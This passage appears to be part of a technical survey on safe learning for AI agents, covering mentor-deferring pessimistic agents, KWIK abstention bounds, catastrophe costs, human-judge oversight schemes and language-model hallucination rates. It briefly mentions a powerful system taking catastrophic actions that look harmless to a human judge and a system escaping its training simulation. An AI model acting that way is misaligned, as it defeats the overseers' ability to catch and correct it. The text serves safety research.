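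Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The usual route has a value of 0.7 in all of them. A shortcut has a value of 0.9 in the first two models and 0.1 in the others, where a bridge collapses. An agent that averages over its beliefs values the shortcut at 0.82 and takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps three models, so it values the shortcut at 0.1 and stays on the usual route. With β = 0.85, it keeps only two and takes the shortcut.

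A pessimistic agent explores little, so it needs a mentor to show it new things. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the example, suppose β = 0.95 and the agent draws the first model and a mentor who takes the shortcut. The mentor's value is then 0.2 above the agent's worst-case value, so if the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 10%. Over time, it sees where the shortcut leads without choosing it.

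Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least that of the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, the designers can set β high enough that, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers do not have to know how to specify the event.

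These results need neither a distance measure nor a finite set of states, but the computation is intractable in general, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no convergence rates. The comparison with the mentor is also weaker than in the 2025 theorem because it starts from the situation the agent has already reached, so matching the mentor may be easy after an irreversible error.

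In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is now the size of a loss. If the value it expects from its best policy falls below a threshold, an override hands control to the mentor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines when a learned approximation would hand over at the same moments as the ideal agent. The two are sure to agree if the ideal agent's value is more than (L + 1)·b + ζ away from the threshold, where b bounds the error in predicting what will happen and ζ the error in planning. With b = 0.01 and ζ = 0.02, this margin is 0.13 for L = 10 but about 10 for L = 1,000, so an agent that allows for larger losses needs more accurate predictions to keep the margin small.

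### Mentors who err or are slow

A guarantee relative to a bad mentor is worth little, because any agent's regret in the survival model is close to zero if the mentor is almost certain to cause a disaster eventually. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to give up the application.

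Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from the known class, but a tired person will not always do so. Suppose the mentor gives one wrong answer and the agent stores it. The distance check then treats that action as familiar for every input close to the stored one. With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the 2025 threshold of 0.001, about 2,000 of a million inputs are close enough. For these inputs, only the learned policy can keep the agent from repeating the mistake.

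Cohen and Hutter point out a further weakness of mentors who watch and intervene. A person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a complicated sequence themselves. Their mentor, like that of Plaut and colleagues, therefore chooses actions instead of judging the agent's plans.

Some methods can do better than a mentor who makes mistakes. According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches optimal reward in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. It assumes a finite number of possible environments. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for an expert's answer and may then correct it. Its regret bound covers both badly chosen purchases and the errors made while learning the corrections, and it assumes that the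 best correction for each expert follows a fixed linear rule. Plaut and colleagues' agents could not learn such corrections because they never find out how good an answer was.

All these mentors answer before anything else happens. But a car that asks for help at an icy bend keeps moving while it waits, and none of these guarantees includes the risk of waiting. Answering also takes time: if each of the 534,000 questions in the ten-dimensional example took a minute, the mentor would need 8,900 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. The later work *Learning When Not to Learn* replaces questions with abstentions because of the cost of a capable mentor.

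## What zero-mistake guarantees cover when an error has no cost ceiling

An agent that asks a mentor accepts a small risk in many rounds and tries to keep the total low. A KWIK learner can sometimes avoid the risk altogether. If some rule in a finite class H is exactly right and the observations contain no noise, enumeration never makes a mistake, so it doesn't matter how much a mistake would cost. Let a be the cost of an abstention and M the cost of a mistake. The total cost is at most

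a·(|H| − 1)

for every M, even an infinite one. For the 1,024 thresholds, this is 1,023a. The halving algorithm never abstains, but its ten possible mistakes can cost 10M, which is more than 1,023a once a mistake costs over 102 times as much as an abstention. The regret bounds for a fixed abstention price also grow with M.

This result no longer holds if observations are noisy, if the true rule may lie outside H, or if the model tolerates small errors.

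### Noise adds little to the cost

With noise, a KWIK learner still has a probability of up to δ of making an inaccurate prediction. Its expected cost is at most

a·B(ε, δ) + δ·M,

where M now stands for the total damage in a failed run. This can be much more than the cost of a single error, because the coin learner repeats a bad estimate in every later round.

If a = 1 and δ = 1/M, the second term is 1. With ε = 0.1, the coin learner then abstains about 380 times when M is 1,000 and 1,071 times when M is a billion, so a mistake that does a million times as much damage requires fewer than three times as many abstentions. The total cost is lowest when δ = 50/M, at about 234 for M = 1,000 and 925 for M = 1 billion.

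But no fixed δ above zero is enough when the cost M has no ceiling, because δ·M grows in proportion to M. Setting δ to zero doesn't work either, because the learner would then abstain forever. For any realistic M, though, noise is a minor problem. M would need more than 8,600 digits before the coin learner had to abstain a million times.

### A false assumption can cost q·M

The theorems also assume that the target is in H. Let q be the probability that this is false. For the coin, it could mean that the coin wears down and its probability of heads changes. The expected cost is then at most

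a·B(ε, δ) + (δ + q)·M.

Abstaining more often at the start does not reduce q·M, because the coin may change after the learner has stopped watching it. The table shows the three terms for a = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 1/M and q = 0.1%.

| Damage in a failed run (M) | Abstentions | Expected loss from noise | Expected loss from a false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 380 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 725 | 1 | 1,000 |
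| 1,000,000,000 | 1,071 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The last column is an upper bound because a learner with a false assumption may still make no mistakes. In the shelf example, it errs only if the environment shows it certain points. Still, when a mistake costs a billion, the bound is as high as the cost of abstaining in all million rounds, so the theorem gives no reason to let the learner predict.

The designer can lower q before the run by choosing a larger class. In the bar with ten patrons, memorization abstains up to 1,024 times and enumeration up to 55, but memorization assumes only that the same group always has the same outcome. Its 969 extra abstentions are worthwhile if the weaker assumption reduces q by more than 969a/M, which is about 0.1 percentage points for a = 1 and M = 1,000,000. With 40 patrons, memorization could require about 1.1 trillion abstentions. q would still not be zero,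 because a fight might depend on the football results as well as on who is there.

Random checks on the learner's own predictions, like those VUE makes, can eventually expose a false assumption. But a learner that checks 1% of its predictions misses the first error 99 times out of 100, so the checks will usually expose the problem too late if a single error is catastrophic.

### Errors that the model permits

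A learner that estimates a probability may be off by up to ε in every round without violating its guarantee.

Suppose a robot has to decide whether to cross a bridge that collapses with an unknown probability p, and a collapse causes a loss of M = 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the coin learner may report p = 0 when p is 0.1, and the average loss per crossing is then 100. To limit the average loss to 1, ε has to be 1/M. If δ is also 1/M, the KWIK bound becomes M²·ln(2M)/2, or about 3.8 million abstentions.

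Hoeffding's inequality asks for more tests than necessary when the event is rare. If the bridge holds in each of n independent tests, then p is below ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. About 6,900 tests without a collapse are enough for M = 1,000. The number still grows slightly faster than M and reaches about 21 billion when M is a billion. The tests also have to be harmless, for example with an unmanned load, because otherwise a collapse during a test costs M too.

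### Why AI safety researchers took up KWIK

In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed KWIK learning as a model for safe AI systems. They wanted guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, because a small mistake in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*).

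An old story about a neural network illustrates the problem. The network was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it learned to recognise the weather because all the photos of Soviet tanks showed sunny days and all the photos of American tanks showed cloudy ones. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on an American tank in bright sunshine and ask a person for the label.

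Taylor and colleagues also considered conformal prediction and active learning. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases, which isn't enough if a single error is unacceptable. Most active-learning guarantees assume that the inputs in use resemble those in training, which would no longer be true if the Soviets started disguising their tanks after learning about the classifier. KWIK allows for such changes and still limits the number of questions the learner asks.

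jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, makes a similar case and describes a KWIK learner with 100 experts that predict how a person would answer a question. jessicat only requires one expert to be good relative to the learner's own abilities, so the learner may still make errors that a better predictor would avoid.

Both texts acknowledge that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for small finite classes and low-dimensional linear ones. Taylor and colleagues hoped for variants that work for neural networks, and expected these to need different statistical assumptions. The later lower bounds support that expectation, since even a single ReLU unit can require exponentially many abstentions.

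They also saw that the true hypothesis might be missing. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk from the previous year, the speaker says that "the actual universe won't be in your hypothesis class", because the hypotheses have to fit in the system's head. The talk proposes a weaker condition, the *grain of truth*. The system assigns a probability Q(f) to each possible labelling rule f, the unknown correct probabilities are P(f), and

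Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

for every f and some number k.

The true probability of any event is then at most k times the system's own estimate. A system that keeps its estimated probability of a catastrophe below 1/(kM) therefore has an expected loss of at most 1. With k = 1,000 and M = 1,000,000, the estimate has to stay below one in a billion. The designer has to be certain of k instead of the class, and no finite k works if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. MIRI reported promising initial results for this approach but had not finished the research. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post on learning to avoid catastrophes, also relies on a grain of truth and describes its conditions as "very tricky to meet".

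### When abstaining is safe

In all these calculations, abstaining has a small, fixed cost. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders more tests, which take time and money but are usually far less costly than a wrong diagnosis. They also mention a self-driving car that returns control to the driver. If the driver is asleep, returning control can be as bad as steering the wrong way.

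Suppose each abstention leads to the same catastrophe as a mistake with probability s. On the 1,024 thresholds, a KWIK learner then causes up to 1,023s catastrophes in expectation, while a learner allowed one mistake causes at most 1 + 43s. The KWIK learner's guarantee is worse if s is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Because abstentions and mistakes risk the same catastrophe, raising M, even to infinity, does not help the KWIK learner.

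Abstaining also requires someone who can give the right answer. In the tank example, the LessWrong wiki page *Inductive ambiguity* describes a system that tests its boundary by showing the user random pixels of medium brightness. The user doesn't know what the system is trying to learn and answers "not tanks". Each answer is correct, but the system concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks.

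A wrong answer does even more damage because it makes the learner delete the true rule, and with two labels the learner can't detect the mistake. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, a learner that asks 1,023 questions has about a 10% chance of deleting the true rule, so more abstentions can increase q. Asking three people and taking the majority reduces that chance to about 0.003% if their errors are independent, but it doesn't help if all three misunderstand the question in the same way.

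Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, notes that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge. He suggests that the judge should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system under review.

Christiano also assumes that the agent cannot consult the judge while acting, because there is no time to review each action. A KWIK learner in that position needs a safe default action, as the car at the icy bend does, but the theorems do not provide one.

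There can also be too many questions for a person to check. The Arbital article *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, of which a person has time to answer only one. A day goes badly if any of the system's answers is unacceptable. Checking one question a day at random would not be enough, because an error that affects one question in 100,000 would occur about once a day but be found only about once in 274 years.

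The forum post *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes Christiano's proposal to ask the person about questions on which the predictors disagree. Without noise, this is enumeration, which is much faster than random checks, but eliminating the bad ones among 1,024 predictors could still take almost three years at one answer a day. If the predictors disagree on ten questions in one day, the system must leave nine of them unanswered. A KWIK bound limits the total number of abstentions but allows all of them to fall on one day.

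### How well language models abstain

Today's language models can also decline to answer, but their error rates are far above the values of δ in these calculations. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge with a score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Scores have improved a great deal since Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions and reported a best net score of 4.8, even though the new version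 is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walkthrough of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that without web search the model answered 60.1% of another set of difficult questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Even a perfect score would not establish a very small δ. If a model made no errors on 6,000 random questions, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate on such questions is below about one in 2,000.

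### Pricing errors, asking for help and limiting the damage

If M is finite and roughly known, accepting a few mistakes can be better. For M = 1,000, a = 1 and 100 experts, the earlier bounds were 99 for enumeration, if one expert is always right, and 667 for the adjusted rule. Now suppose that, with probability q, the best expert errs once and enumeration drops it, then makes 100 undetected mistakes. The bounds on expected cost become 99 + 100,000q for enumeration and 667 + 1,000q for the adjusted rule. The adjusted rule has the better guarantee if q is above about 0.6%, but it needs to see every label.

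Asking for help does not remove q. A Bayesian agent that asks for help needs a prior that includes the true model of the world, or something close to it. Plaut and colleagues' agents rely on local generalization and a known class of mentor policies. Plaut and colleagues also review methods that satisfy unknown safety constraints without outside help, but these methods start with a policy known to be safe, reset the agent from time to time and let it observe how unsafe its actions were.

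Christiano moves the questions to before deployment and assumes a judge who can examine any record of observations and actions, including invented ones. Before each real episode, the training process searches for situations in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, adds them to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until it finds none. If the search is exhaustive, the number of additions is at most the number of episodes plus the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy.

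An exhaustive search takes exponential time, so Christiano suggests training a second system, the adversary, to look for failures. If the adversary misses one, the agent may still cause a catastrophe after deployment, and he does not think the method can work on its own. He also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objects that this rules out environments that produce a disaster regardless of the agent's actions, unless the judge considers only whether the agent's decisions were bad. *Online Learning 2* adds that failures during training are harmless only if the system can't escape from its simulation.

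*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for methods that let a system abstain on unsafe or uncertain items while keeping regret bounded. Abstention also leaves the training process without responses to the difficult inputs, so the overseer learns less from them.

The institute also asks how much harm a system's mistakes could do at worst, given limits on an adversary's power. An answer would provide the ceiling on M needed for the calculations with noise and false assumptions. If q = 0.1%, restricting what a system can do so that M, the harm from its worst failure, is 10,000 instead of a billion would reduce q·M from a million to 10.
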